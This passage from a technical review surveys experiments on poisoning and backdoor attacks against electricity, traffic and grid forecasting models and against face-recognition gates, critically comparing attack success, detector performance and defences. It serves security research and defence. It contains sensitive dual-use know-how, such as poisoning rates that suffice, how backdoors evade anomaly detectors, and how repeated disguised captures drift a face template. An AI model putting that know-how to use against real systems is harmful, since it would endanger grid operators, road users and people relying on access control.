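In the experiments so far, one organization held all the data and could inspect it. In federated learning, the server receives only the parameters of each household's model and averages them, so it cannot inspect the readings. A household could train its model on absurd readings without any range check detecting them.

In *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks* (2026), Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues at Karlsruhe and Koblenz simulated federated learning among 20 Australian households, using half-hourly records of electricity use and rooftop solar output from 2010 to 2013. They forecast load, solar output and net demand, which is load minus solar output. The households shared models in random clusters of two, and one household in each cluster was malicious. Its parameters therefore made up half of the shared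 model, far more than one participant's would in a large scheme. The researchers chose such small clusters as a stress test.

The malicious household altered the past energy readings used as training inputs but not the labels. In one version, it added random noise. In the other, it trained a stand-in for the shared model on clean data, then used a second neural network to find the changes that would most mislead the stand-in. The changes could be as large as 0.9 on the study's normalized scale, nearly eight times the typical error of the clean load forecast.

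The researchers measured the harm to the honest households by root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors. The often-quoted 131% increase is for solar output under the optimized attack. For load, the optimized attack raised the error by 46% and random noise raised it by 20%. The researchers suggest that solar output is more vulnerable because it follows much the same pattern in every household, so an attack that works on one model also works on the others. Household load is more erratic. Under the optimized attack, load error rose by 38% in a network that combines several small specialist networks and by 62% in a plain one.

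For net demand, stronger interference did not always do more harm. The optimized attack raised the error by 49% at two-thirds of the maximum strength but by only 27% at full strength, no more than random noise did. With so few households, some of the differences between settings may be due to chance.

Sievers and colleagues tested four defences: enlarging the clusters from two households to five, giving less weight to participants whose models did badly on trusted validation data, letting each honest household retrain the shared model on its own records, and combining all three. The table shows the change in the honest households' error relative to a clean system without defences. The first figure in each cell is for random noise and the second for the optimized attack.

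| Defence | Load | Solar output | Net demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +20% / +46% | +41% / +131% | +27% / +27% |
| Clusters of five | +3% / +1% | +19% / +35% | +6% / +9% |
| Weighting by validation error | +17% / +4% | +17% / +2% | +23% / +4% |
| Local retraining | −11% / −11% | −1% / −2% | −13% / −13% |
| All three combined | −17% / −17% | +2% / +1% | −18% / −18% |

The comparison overstates how well local retraining removes the attack's effect, because the clean model was not retrained. Retraining on a household's own records would probably improve even a model that nobody had attacked, so the negative figures combine the removal of the attack's effect with the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning. The larger clusters benefited from a lower share of malicious participants, which fell from a half to a fifth because each cluster still contained only one malicious household. If an attacker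 can enrol more households as the clusters grow, much of that protection may disappear.

In a second experiment, the malicious household altered its data only between 10:30 and 12:30. The error in those two hours rose by as much as 48%, again for solar output. The largest rise for load was 14%, caused by random noise. The paper calls this a backdoor triggered by the time of day, which is a much simpler trigger than the hidden patterns other researchers have used to try to steer grid decisions. The name fits fairly well for load, because the error in the remaining hours rose by no more than 5%. But for solar output under the optimized attack, the error in the remaining hours also rose by 25%, so ordinary accuracy scores would have revealed that something was wrong.

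Weighting by validation error left load forecasts in the targeted hours 12% to 13% worse than the clean model's, about as bad as with no defence. A validation score averaged over the whole day probably dilutes damage confined to two hours. Local retraining again brought the error down to the clean model's level or slightly below.

The study examines only the forecasts. A worse forecast could make a home battery charge at the wrong time, and nobody watches each household's forecast the way operators watch the system load. The simulation did not address whether such errors would add up to a problem for the grid.

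### Fewer exchanges with the server

A change of training schedule appears to offer protection without drawbacks. In *Rethinking Federated Learning*, Manzoor, Shabiar and colleagues (2024) divided hourly load data from one utility area of the American grid operator PJM among ten participants. One of them was malicious and had full (white-box) knowledge of the system. It tampered with the parameters it sent to the server, which is model poisoning rather than data poisoning because all the training data stayed clean. This attacker had more freedom than someone who can only falsify readings.

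The average MAPE was 1.4% without an attack. The attack raised it to 92.3% when participants made one local pass through the data before each of 1,000 exchanges with the server. The error under attack fell as participants trained longer between exchanges, with the total kept at about 1,000 passes. It was 68.1% with two passes before each of 500 exchanges, 22.5% with five passes and 200 exchanges, and 4.3% with ten passes and 100 exchanges.

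Manzoor and colleagues attribute the improvement to fewer exchanges, which give the attacker fewer opportunities, and to longer training on honest data, which overwrites what the attacker inserted. The experiment changed both together, so it cannot separate their effects. An earlier test in the same paper, apparently with only 100 exchanges and two training passes before each, had an error of 92.2% under attack. If fewer exchanges protect the model, that error should have been below the 68.1% for 500 exchanges.

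Sievers and colleagues' results also suggest that the schedule alone is not enough. Their households exchanged parameters only three times and trained at length in between, yet the attack still did considerable harm. Their attacker held half the weight in each cluster, whereas Manzoor and colleagues' attacker was one of ten. The successful defences in both studies involve long training on records that the honest participants hold themselves, which works only as long as those records are clean.

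Control room operators would reject a forecast with an error of 92% within an hour. The 4.3% error that remained after the change of schedule is more worrying in practice because, although it is three times the clean error, operators could mistake it for a week of ordinary poor forecasting.

### From a wrong forecast to a power cut

Evidence of how forecast errors affect dispatch comes from evasion attacks rather than poisoning. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) left the training data alone and falsified the temperature forecasts that a trained model received. Their black-box attacker did not know the model's parameters but had either a copy of the historical data or permission to query the model a limited number of times.

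On Swiss load data, three neural networks had forecast errors between 1.5% and 1.7% with correct temperatures. Changing the temperatures by at most 4°F (2.2°C) raised the errors to between 9% and 13%. Weather forecasts are often off by 4°F, so a check for implausible temperatures would have had little basis for flagging the changes. These networks are outdated, and newer ones may respond differently.

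The researchers then simulated how an operator would use the forecast. One program chose which of seven generators would run the next day, based on the forecast plus a 3% reserve. A second program then had to meet the actual load with those generators. When the attack lowered the forecast, often by more than 1,000 MW on a system of 6,500 to 9,500 MW, too few generators were running. The simulated operator had to cut customers off on 27% to 31% of the days in a ten-week test. When the attack raised the forecast, it only increased costs.

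A follow-up paper, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), added a 14-node transmission network. Its power stations could supply over one and a half times the yearly peak demand, and with correct forecasts the operator never had to cut off any customers. An attacker who knew the network and falsified the weather data for a single node's forecast could still cause power cuts on more than 40 of 122 days, because some of the stations that were needed had not been switched on.

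These rates are almost certainly too high for a real grid. In the simulations, nobody reviewed the forecast, and the operator could not schedule more power stations later. PJM's routine included a staff review and later checks. Switzerland can also import power from its neighbours, which the first simulation left out.

The results still matter for data poisoning, because a generator schedule depends on the forecast, whatever caused the error in it. A model trained on false records that forecasts 1,000 MW too little would leave the same stations switched off. By the rule for least squares, halving a random quarter of the load records would lower the forecast by about 12.5%, roughly the size of error in the Swiss simulation. But Luo and colleagues and Sievers and colleagues measured only forecast errors, so the link between a corrupted archive and a power cut is still inferred from two separate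 sets of experiments.

### Price forecasts and factory schedules

A larger forecast error does not always lead to a worse decision. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) studied demand response, in which factories shift production to the hours when electricity is cheap. The attack was again evasion. A white-box attacker altered the inputs of a model that forecasts German electricity prices, and the factory used the resulting forecast to schedule its production for the day.

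One version of the attack was designed to make the price forecast as wrong as possible, and the other to make expensive hours look cheap and cheap hours look expensive. The first caused forecast errors two to three times as large, but the second cost the factory more. Suppose electricity costs €50 in one hour and €100 in the next, and the factory needs to run in only one of them. If the forecast prices are €150 and €200, each is wrong by €100, but the factory still picks the cheaper hour. If they are €80 and €70, each is wrong by only €30, but the factory picks the wrong hour and pays twice as much.

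Without an attack, the most flexible simulated factory spent 8.3% less on electricity than it would have by running at a constant rate. When the changes to the inputs were small enough to be hard to notice, factories kept about 90% of their savings, so the attack would have raised the most flexible factory's electricity bill by less than 1%. The limit for "hard to notice" was a subjective judgement of how the altered data looked, and the main cost results come from a single month, November 2024.

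The worst outcome of a bad schedule for a factory is a higher bill, while a grid operator can face more serious consequences. But the lesson about measuring harm also applies to load forecasts, because MAPE gives the same weight to an underestimate at the evening peak and an overestimate of the same percentage at 3 a.m.

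## Experiments on hidden triggers in power and traffic forecasting

A corrupted archive that makes every forecast worse gives the operator a reason to look for the cause. A backdoored forecaster gives no such reason, because its forecasts stay accurate until someone places the trigger in its input. Obioma and colleagues write the future that such a model learns from as

Y = Y₀ + T × Δ

where Y₀ is the true future, T is 1 if the recent history ends with the trigger and 0 if it does not, and Δ is the change that the attacker wants in the forecast.

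Suppose a road sensor usually counts 300 vehicles in five minutes, the attacker wants a forecast of 400 after the trigger, and 3% of the training windows contain the trigger followed by a false count of 400. A model too simple to recognise the trigger would always forecast the average, 303. A large neural network can learn to forecast 300 without the trigger and 400 with it, so the false examples have almost no effect on its ordinary forecasts.

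Clean validation data contain no trigger (T = 0 in every window), so the model could forecast 400 or 4,000 vehicles after a trigger without changing its score. Validating on a held-back part of the corrupted archive can be even worse. If 3% of the held-back windows contain the trigger and the false future, the backdoored model's forecasts match that false future, while a clean model misses by 100 vehicles in each of those windows. These misses add about 3 vehicles to the clean model's average error, so an operator comparing the two would choose the backdoored model.

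One series supplies both the history and the labels, so the attacker only has to write the trigger into the archived series, followed by false values, to plant the backdoor. To use it, the attacker must later get the trigger into the live readings too, which is itself a false data injection.

### BackTime and California's road sensors

*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first backdoor attack on forecasts of many related series. The attacker could alter the training data but did not control the training. The experiments used five datasets: three of readings from California's highway sensors, one of weather records, and one of load and oil temperature at a Chinese transformer. On the highway data, the models used the past hour of readings, in five-minute steps, to predict the next hour.

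Lin and colleagues poisoned 30% of the series at 3% of the timestamps. Each chosen timestamp marks a stretch of eleven altered readings, so if the stretches do not overlap, a third of the readings in those series are false, or about a tenth of the training set. The attack still worked with half as many timestamps.

The table shows averages over three forecasters. Ordinary error is the mean absolute error (MAE) on inputs without a trigger. MAE is the average gap between the forecast and the actual value, in the data's own units. The last two columns show how far the forecast was from the attacker's chosen pattern, so a low figure after poisoning means the attack succeeded.

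| Data | Ordinary error, unpoisoned | Ordinary error, poisoned | Distance from attacker's pattern, unpoisoned | Distance from attacker's pattern, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, 358 sensors | 17.3 | 18.2 | 35.6 | 17.5 |
| Roads, 307 sensors | 24.3 | 22.6 | 46.8 | 26.2 |
| Roads, 170 sensors | 19.3 | 19.7 | 40.7 | 21.5 |
| Weather | 12.8 | 8.4 | 94.4 | 15.5 |
| Transformer | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.41 |

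On the largest road network, the triggered forecasts were about as close to the attacker's pattern as ordinary forecasts were to the true values. After poisoning, the error of ordinary forecasts was 6% higher on that network but lower on three of the other datasets, including a third lower on the weather data. Poisoning is unlikely to have caused that large an improvement, so some of these differences probably reflect chance in training.

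The attack's success depended on the victim's model. Lin and colleagues designed the triggers using one forecaster, FEDformer, as a stand-in for the victim's model. On the largest road network, the attack cut the distance by 65% when the victim also used FEDformer, but by only 27% when the victim used TimesNet. A crude trigger of fixed random values still cut the average distance from 35.6 to 22.0, so an attacker with write access may not need much skill. All three forecasters date from 2021 to 2023 and are now outdated, but later studies have planted backdoors in newer ones.

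Lin and colleagues argued that people cannot reliably judge such series by eye, so they used two automatic anomaly detectors to test whether the altered data would stand out. A detector's AUC is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen altered stretch as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. The two detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

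### BadTime and month-long forecasts

BackTime's forecasts reached only twelve steps ahead. In *BadTime*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) steered forecasts of up to 720 steps, or 30 days of hourly data. They used hourly electricity records from 321 customers, four sets of transformer readings, weather records and exchange rates, but no road traffic data. They poisoned 10% of the training examples by default, and the attack still worked at 1%.

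On the electricity data, the forecasts' average distance from the attacker's pattern fell from 0.77 for unpoisoned models to 0.26 for poisoned ones, on a normalized scale. BackTime's method, applied to the same task, reduced the distance only to 0.74. But each test steered a single series, so the attack on the electricity data falsified the forecast for one customer out of 321. When Xiang and colleagues tried to steer more series at once in a set of seven, the attack grew steadily weaker.

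Across all seven datasets and six forecasters, ordinary error rose by an average of 0.7%, but some changes were larger. For iTransformer, one of the newer forecasters, ordinary error on the electricity data rose from 0.245 to 0.283, or about 16%. A customer might notice that increase if they had a reliable earlier figure to compare it with, which they would lack if they had never trained the model before.

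Xiang and colleagues assume the customer sends its data and choice of model to an outside training service run by the attacker. The attacker can then change both the data and the training procedure. The customer's archive stays clean, so an audit of it would find nothing wrong. The only false data the customer could inspect are the live readings that carry the trigger. Two detectors scored close to chance on these readings, with average AUCs from 0.44 to 0.63. The same detectors did better on test data altered by BackTime's method, with average AUCs of 0.60 to 0.80 on three of the transformer datasets. How well BackTime avoids detection therefore depends on the data and on how the defender sets up the detector.

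Because the customer still holds clean data, it can try to remove the backdoor after delivery. Xiang and colleagues tested this on TimesNet with three datasets. Retraining the delivered model on 5% of the original data removed 18% to 52% of the backdoor's effect, and retraining on half of the data removed 86% to 95%. A customer that can do that much training has less reason to outsource it. After every attempt, ordinary accuracy stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model whether or not the backdoor had survived, so the customer could not use it to check whether the attempt had worked.

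### Delayed activation

In BackTime, the false pattern begins immediately after the trigger and at the same moment in every affected series. In *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the trigger also determines when the false pattern appears, and the delay can differ from one road to the next. An investigator who looks only at the readings just before a strange forecast value could therefore miss the trigger.

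The attacker in this study could alter the training data but knew nothing about the victim's model. The attack altered the same shares of timestamps and series as BackTime and was tested on the same three sets of road data. On the 358-sensor network, the better of its two versions brought forecasts to within 17.2 of the attacker's pattern, compared with 22.0 for BackTime's method on the same delayed task. On the 170-sensor network, the figures were 17.5 and 25.1. An anomaly detector scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on the altered road data.

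The main comparison shows that this attack beats others, but it doesn't show how far the attack moved the forecasts because it includes no unpoisoned model. The poisoned models had an ordinary error of 18.3 on the 358-sensor network. Lin and colleagues' unpoisoned models had an error of 17.3 on the same data with the same three types of forecaster, so ordinary accuracy probably changed little.

The delays in the experiments were also much shorter than those Liu and colleagues envisage. They describe an attacker who causes false congestion forecasts on several roads in sequence, with delays of up to two and a half hours. In the road experiments, the forecast covered one hour and the false pattern took up 35 minutes of it, so the longest possible delay was 25 minutes.

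### Altering a dataset or running the training

The attacker in BackTime and in the delayed attack could be a supplier of sensor data or someone who tampers with a public dataset that others download. This attacker must prepare the false data in advance and hope that the backdoor works however the victim trains the model. In BadTime, the attacker trains the model, so they can check whether the backdoor works and adjust the training until it does.

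Xiang and colleagues' tests indicate how much the attack gains from control over training. With TimesNet on one of the transformer datasets, the full attack reduced the distance to the attacker's pattern from 0.78 to 0.31. When they replaced their modified training objective with a standard one, the distance fell only to 0.56. More than half of the effect therefore depended on a change that an attacker could not make by editing the data alone. Even the weaker version adjusted the trigger during training, which an attacker with access only to the dataset could not do with the victim's model. The result that 1% of poisoned examples is enough applies to a dishonest training company, and an intruder in a meter archive would probably need more.

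All three attacks also require access to the live input, which the experiments assume the attacker has. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could tamper with a few meters or compromise a data feed. Liu and colleagues say that someone could in principle create a trigger physically by interfering with traffic at a junction, but they did not test this. Protecting the live feed can therefore stop an attacker from activating a backdoor already in the model.

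### Forecast errors and harm on the road

Lin and colleagues warn that manipulated forecasts could mistime traffic lights and cause widespread congestion. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues connected a forecaster to simulated traffic lights or drivers. Both teams measured only forecast errors, so their experiments do not show how much manipulated forecasts would affect journey times, queues or accidents.

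Such harm is plausible, but its size depends on steps these studies leave out. A false forecast of congestion has no effect if the signal controller relies on live counts, but if a navigation service passes it on, drivers may avoid a clear road and crowd onto another. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025) studies the poisoning of other applications in intelligent transportation systems (ITS). The lack of a measured effect on traffic is therefore a limit of the road experiments described here and may not apply to the whole field.

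### GridTroj and the operation of local power networks

*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) traces how a backdoor in an electricity forecaster affects the grid operator's decisions. Its attack, GridTroj, targets distribution networks, the local grids that deliver power to customers, and was tested on four standard networks with 13, 33, 69 and 123 nodes. The forecaster predicted the next day in quarter-hour steps, including solar and wind output. An optimization program made operating decisions from that forecast, and the researchers calculated what those decisions would cost under the conditions that actually occurred.

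The experiments covered three tasks. Voltage control sets transformers and other equipment to reduce power losses and keep voltages within limits. Economic dispatch schedules batteries and purchases from the main grid at the lowest cost. The third task combines the other two and adds electric vehicle charging. The table shows averages over the four networks, with 200 scenarios for each task on each network. Excess cost is measured against the best decisions possible with perfect knowledge of the day. A voltage violation is a voltage more than 5% above or below its nominal value.

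| Task | Excess cost, no attack | Excess cost, GridTroj | Voltage violations, no attack | Voltage violations, GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0% | 87.3% | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Economic dispatch | 1.3% | 18.5% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Combined, with vehicle charging | 3.1% | 27.8% | 0.14% | 0.48% |

The cost in the voltage control task includes penalties for voltage violations, so the 87.3% is not all wasted electricity. Violations multiplied but remained rare, at most 1.14% on any network. In all three tasks, the excess cost was lowest on the 123-node network, at 45%, 15% and 20%. Real distribution networks can be much larger, but the results do not show that size alone offers protection, because the test networks also differed in their equipment.

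GridTroj is designed to produce false forecasts that damage the operating decision. BackTime is designed only to reproduce a fixed pattern, and in the same tests it caused excess costs of 46%, 13% and 17%. BackTime's forecasts deviated further than GridTroj's but did less harm. Kortmann and Cramer found the same with factory schedules, where the largest forecast error was not the most expensive one. The attack also worked best on the most accurate forecaster, so upgrading to a more accurate model may make a backdoor more effective.

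On clean inputs, the backdoored model's average error was between 4% and 16% higher than an unpoisoned model's, with the largest rise on the smallest network. Two anomaly detectors trained on clean data had AUCs of 0.504 and 0.505 on GridTroj's poisoned data, which is no better than guessing. They did better against BackTime, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73. Simple physical checks, such as looking for solar output at night or wind power that did not match the wind speed, also caught some of the data altered by BackTime and BadTime. GridTroj's data contained almost no such inconsistencies.

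One day on the 33-node network shows how the costs arose. The backdoored model forecast too much solar power, so the schedule did not charge the batteries enough in advance. In the evening the network ran short, so the operator bought power at peak prices and cut or interrupted vehicle charging. The false forecast did not change the operator's settings for the main transformer and the capacitor banks, which regulate the voltage.

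When the operator could reduce vehicle charging at short notice, the attack only raised costs. Otherwise, the optimization program found no schedule that met all the network's limits. Chen and colleagues call this a severe security failure, but they did not simulate what would happen next, such as equipment disconnecting or customers losing power. They also note that the outcome depends on how each utility runs its network. In the simulation, the program acted on every forecast, and there were no staff to question an unusually sunny one.

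There is also some doubt about who could carry out this attack. Chen and colleagues describe it as black-box, with an attacker who sees only the inputs and outputs of the forecaster and the operating program, but their method trains the forecaster and the trigger together. The results fit best with a dishonest or compromised forecasting company. They are weaker evidence about what an outsider could do if they could only add false records to an archive.

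### Why older defences failed

Most defences against backdoors come from image classification. In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted thirteen of them to forecasting and tested them against attacks that altered only the dataset. Ten act before, during or after training, and three inspect inputs while the model is in use. The table shows how the ten and the researchers' own method performed against BackTime on the 358-sensor road network. A good defence keeps the ordinary error low and triggered forecasts far from the attacker's pattern.

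| Defence | Ordinary error | Distance from attacker's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Filtering out suspicious windows (three methods) | 18.6–18.7 | 14.0–15.2 |
| Judging windows by how fast the model learns them (two methods) | 18.8–19.2 | 14.5–15.9 |
| Reconstructing the trigger to remove it (one method) | 18.4 | 14.4 |
| Repairing the trained model with clean data (three methods) | 18.6–18.9 | 18.2–19.7 |
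| Planting a harmless backdoor to displace the hostile one (one method) | 19.0 | 22.4 |
| TimeGuard | 18.0 | 39.3 |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the failures partly to dilution. The filters evaluate each window as a whole, and about 70% of the sensors in a poisoned window show correct readings, which hide the false ones. A method that tries to reconstruct the trigger across all sensors has the same difficulty.

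The second reason is the speed of learning. An image classifier often learns poisoned examples unusually fast, and some defences use this to find them. A forecaster, however, learned the poisoned windows about as easily as the clean ones, and the slight difference disappeared within the first few passes through the data. Overlapping windows make the difference even harder to detect, because many contain only part of an altered stretch.

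The four methods in the table that helped somewhat all need a set of records that the defender knows to be clean. Few operators have one unless they keep a second, independent record of the same quantities. The three defences that inspect live inputs did little better than chance, and the best had an average AUC of 0.55. They were also slow. The slowest took 278 seconds for 200 forecasts, or about 1.4 seconds each. An hourly load forecast could easily accommodate that delay, so their poor accuracy is the greater obstacle.

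TimeGuard evaluates each sensor separately within each window and needs no verified clean data. It begins training on a small set of readings that pass two tests. The first uses a second model trained to predict the past from the future. The attacker has planted a link from the trigger to a false future, but not the reverse, so this model tends to fit poisoned windows badly. The second test rejects windows that resemble many others unusually closely, because a successful backdoor needs many similar examples. TimeGuard then gradually adds more data, up to half of the total. When Nguyen and colleagues changed it to evaluate whole windows instead of separate sensors, it no longer protected the forecasting model.

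The distance of 39.3 suggests that TimeGuard removed most of the backdoor, since Lin and colleagues' unpoisoned models were 35.6 from the attacker's pattern on the same road data. But a forecast can be far from that pattern and still be wrong. Against a simpler attack with a random trigger, TimeGuard's forecasts were 104.7 away, about three times as far as an unpoisoned model's, so they may have been wrong in some other way. The live readings still contain the trigger's false values, which can mislead even a model without a backdoor.

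TimeGuard's results were weaker on the transformer data, where it raised the ordinary error by 14% under the BackTime attack, well above the 5% limit that Nguyen and colleagues emphasise for their main road tests. It moved the forecasts only slightly further from the attacker's pattern than the best older method did (1.44 against 1.42). Training took about 1.6 times as long on the road data.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested TimeGuard against an attacker who knew how it works and had redesigned the poisoned data to evade it. On the road data, the distance from the attacker's pattern fell from 39.3 to 30.6, still twice the 15.3 of an undefended model under the same attack. Avoiding detection also made the attack somewhat less accurate, because a model learns the backdoor less reliably from poisoned examples that differ more from one another.

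## Experiments on face recognition and other biometric systems

An attacker needs access to an archive or a meter to corrupt a load forecaster. Some face-recognition systems update their templates from whoever stands in front of the camera, so an attacker can corrupt them just by visiting the camera repeatedly, without any computer access. Changing what the recognition network learns requires write access to a supplier's image collection. Corrupting an enrolment requires a colluding employee, a false photograph or a clerk's password.

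### How accepted captures move a template

Suppose a face recognition network turned each capture into two numbers, which give a point on a plane. Real networks use hundreds or thousands of numbers. An employee's template is the average of ten captures and lies at (0, 0). The gate accepts any capture within a distance of 1. An intruder's face lies at (1.2, 0.9), which is 1.5 away, so the gate rejects it.

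The intruder then puts on a disguise that moves the capture to (0.8, 0.6), just close enough for the gate to accept it. The update moves the template a tenth of the way there, to (0.08, 0.06), so the next disguised capture can be slightly closer to the intruder's own face. After five captures the template is at (0.4, 0.3), exactly 1 away from the intruder's undisguised face, and the gate opens for it. The employee's usual captures are about 0.5 from the template, so the gate still accepts them and the employee notices nothing.

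The number of disguised captures the intruder needs depends on the update rule. In the example, a new capture always counts for a tenth of the template. If the system instead averages every capture it has accepted, each new one counts for less and the intruder needs seven. For two people who are 3 apart instead of 1.5, the intruder needs 20 captures under the first rule and 68 under the second. Other systems store all accepted captures and admit anyone close enough to any one of them. A single disguised capture is then enough, because the intruder's face is 0.5 away from it.

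In *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (2012), Biggio, Fumera and colleagues worked out this geometry for the two averaging rules and simulated the attack using webcam pictures of 40 people. The simulated attacker knew the victim's template, the features and the thresholds. Under the rule that gives new captures a fixed weight, the attacker's chance of acceptance rose from about 1% to between 10% and 20% after five updates, and to nearly 50% for most victims after ten. The victims' own acceptance rate hardly changed after five updates but fell markedly after ten, by which point some victims would probably have complained.

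The recognition method is long obsolete, and even without an attack it rejected several genuine users more than half the time. *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) extended the attack to other matching methods, several templates per person and attackers who know less about the system.

Lovisotto and colleagues extended the attack to deep neural networks. Their attacker had one photograph of the victim but did not know the stored template and could not feed images directly into the system. In the white-box tests, the attacker knew the network, the matching method and the threshold. The researchers simulated 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim and counted an attack as successful if the system came to accept at least half of the attacker's undisguised pictures. The table gives the range of success rates across three networks, with failed attempts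 included in the count.

| How the system compares a face with the template | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all stored captures | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Average that favours recent captures | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| Nearest stored capture | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| Boundary fitted around the stored captures | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

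The first three rows are in the order one would expect from the map. The error rates for the victim and other people barely changed during the attack, so an operator who watched only those rates would have missed the attack.

In black-box tests, where the attacker had to prepare the disguises on a different network, about 15% of attacks succeeded. Most of the others failed because the system never accepted the disguised captures. A system that demands a PIN after a few rejections would stop many such attackers early. The researchers added the disguises to existing photographs by computer, so nobody had to wear one in front of a camera or pass a liveness check, which tests whether the camera is facing a real person.

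The geometry is not specific to faces. Lovisotto and colleagues noted that Apple's fingerprint and voice recognition at the time also updated their templates, but the researchers tested only face recognition.

### Detecting a template that drifts one way

Ordinary captures differ from the template in many directions, while the attacker's captures all pull it towards one person. The detector that Lovisotto and colleagues proposed measures this. It draws an arrow u from the current template to each new capture and compares consecutive arrows by the cosine of the angle between them:

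cos θ = (u₁ · u₂) / (|u₁| × |u₂|)

In the map example, every arrow points the same way, so the cosine is 1. Two captures that differ from the template in unrelated ways have a cosine near 0. If the cosine exceeds a threshold, the system removes the suspect captures from the template.

Legitimate changes in appearance can also shift a person's captures in a consistent direction, as when a man grows a beard. An earlier defence, which discarded any run of updates that left a fixed region, would have discarded his updates. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore tested their detector on 1.13 million legitimate updates, arranged in sequences in which the person was of similar age, held their head at a similar angle, had facial hair or wore glasses.

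The detector's equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where it misses attacks as often as it flags honest updates, was between 4% and 8% for age, pose and facial hair. It was between 11% and 15% for glasses, with sunglasses causing particular trouble. With all the sequences combined, the rate was between 5% and 8%. Over 99% of attacks set off the detector by the second attempt, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's undisguised pictures.

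At an equal error rate of 7.7%, a site with 1,000 legitimate updates a day would wrongly reject about 77. That is tolerable, because a false alarm only makes a template adapt more slowly. The detector's need for two captures to compare is a more serious limitation, because in a system that matches against the nearest stored capture, around half of the white-box attacks had already succeeded after one capture. Lovisotto and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to avoid it.

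### Backdoors in the recognition network

A backdoor in a face recognition network affects everyone who uses it, whereas a template update affects only one person's record. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues considered a company that replaces staff badges with face recognition, where an insider can add images to the training set but knows neither the network nor the other images. About 50 false images among roughly 600,000 were enough to make the network identify more than 90% of pictures containing a trigger pattern as a chosen employee. When the trigger was one particular picture instead of a pattern, five false images were enough. They also showed that a physical object could serve as the trigger.

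Those networks and the task they performed are now outdated. They were closed-set systems, which can only match a face to a name from the training set. A station gate has to recognise passengers who enrol long after the supplier has finished training, so it needs an open-set system, which compares features. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that the older attacks worked on simple classification but did poorly on open-set recognition. They made backdoors work on open-set systems by changing the loss function used in training, which an attacker could do only by controlling the training itself, as a dishonest training company could.

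Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, showed that corrupted training data alone can plant a backdoor in an open-set network, so operators who trust their training company can still be attacked. The network learns to place every face that carries the trigger in the same small region of the map. If a colluding employee enrols while wearing the trigger, the employee's template falls in that region, and anyone who later wears the same trigger matches it.

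The team, from the security company Thales and French research institutes, tested five network designs. When 5% of the training images carried the trigger and a false identity label, nearly 100% of the attacks on the network alone succeeded. Ordinary accuracy stayed about the same, so a standard acceptance test would not have revealed the backdoor. When the researchers reduced the share of these images for one design, the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time at 0.05%, but at most 4.2% of the time at 0.01%.

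Le Roux and colleagues attribute the sudden failure to training in batches of 1,024 images. When 0.01% of the images are false, about nine batches in ten contain no false image, and the network seems to forget the trigger in between. The limit therefore depends on the training settings and is not a safe level for other systems. The much older closed-set attack worked with only 0.008% of the images.

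Checking the labels would not expose every such attack. *Wicked Oddities* studies a supplier who contributes correctly labelled images of one person and knows nothing about the network or the other people in the collection. The attack was more successful when the supplier chose carefully which images to alter.

### Why a complete gate is harder to fool than one network

A face passes through several networks at a gate. A detector finds the face and marks the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, a liveness check looks for photographs and screens, and a feature extractor produces the numbers for matching. Le Roux and colleagues measured how often an attack got through all of them:

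survival rate = share of faces detected × share that pass the liveness check × share of pairs falsely matched

For a small trigger and a backdoored feature extractor, this was 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978, or 19.8%. The extractor was almost completely compromised, but the uncompromised liveness check rejected about four out of five faces that carried the trigger.

The researchers tested 20 combinations of networks, each with at most one backdoor. The table shows the best survival rates for the combination they describe in most detail. In every case, both the enrolled picture and the later one carried the trigger.

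| Network with the backdoor | Trigger in a small area | Trigger across the whole face |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that misplaces the eyes and mouth | 29.4% | 93.4% |
| Detector that mistakes the trigger for a face | 71.8% | Not tested |
| Liveness check | 52.5% | 82.5% |
| Feature extractor | 19.8% | 71.3% |

A backdoor in the face detector did at least as much damage as one in the recognition network, though a supplier's detector may get less scrutiny. When the detector marks the eyes and mouth in the wrong places, the later networks receive crooked face images unlike any in their training data and perform badly on them.

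The right-hand column probably overstates the danger at a real gate, because a faint pattern over the whole face is hard to wear, though easy to add to a digital image. But in three trials with a backdoored extractor, between 30% and 51% of attacks still got through despite an extra check on image quality.

Le Roux and colleagues also tried physical triggers. In tests with ten volunteers and an everyday object as the trigger, about 70% of the attacks succeeded when the enrolment and the later attempt took place on the same day, but only about 20% did when they took place on different days. The researchers attributed the drop to changes such as lighting. The lower figure is more realistic, because an employee would normally enrol well before an intruder arrives. A printed pattern that the detector mistook for a face succeeded over 95% of the time, but a clerk watching the enrolment would see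 someone presenting a sheet of paper.

### Backdoors in the liveness check

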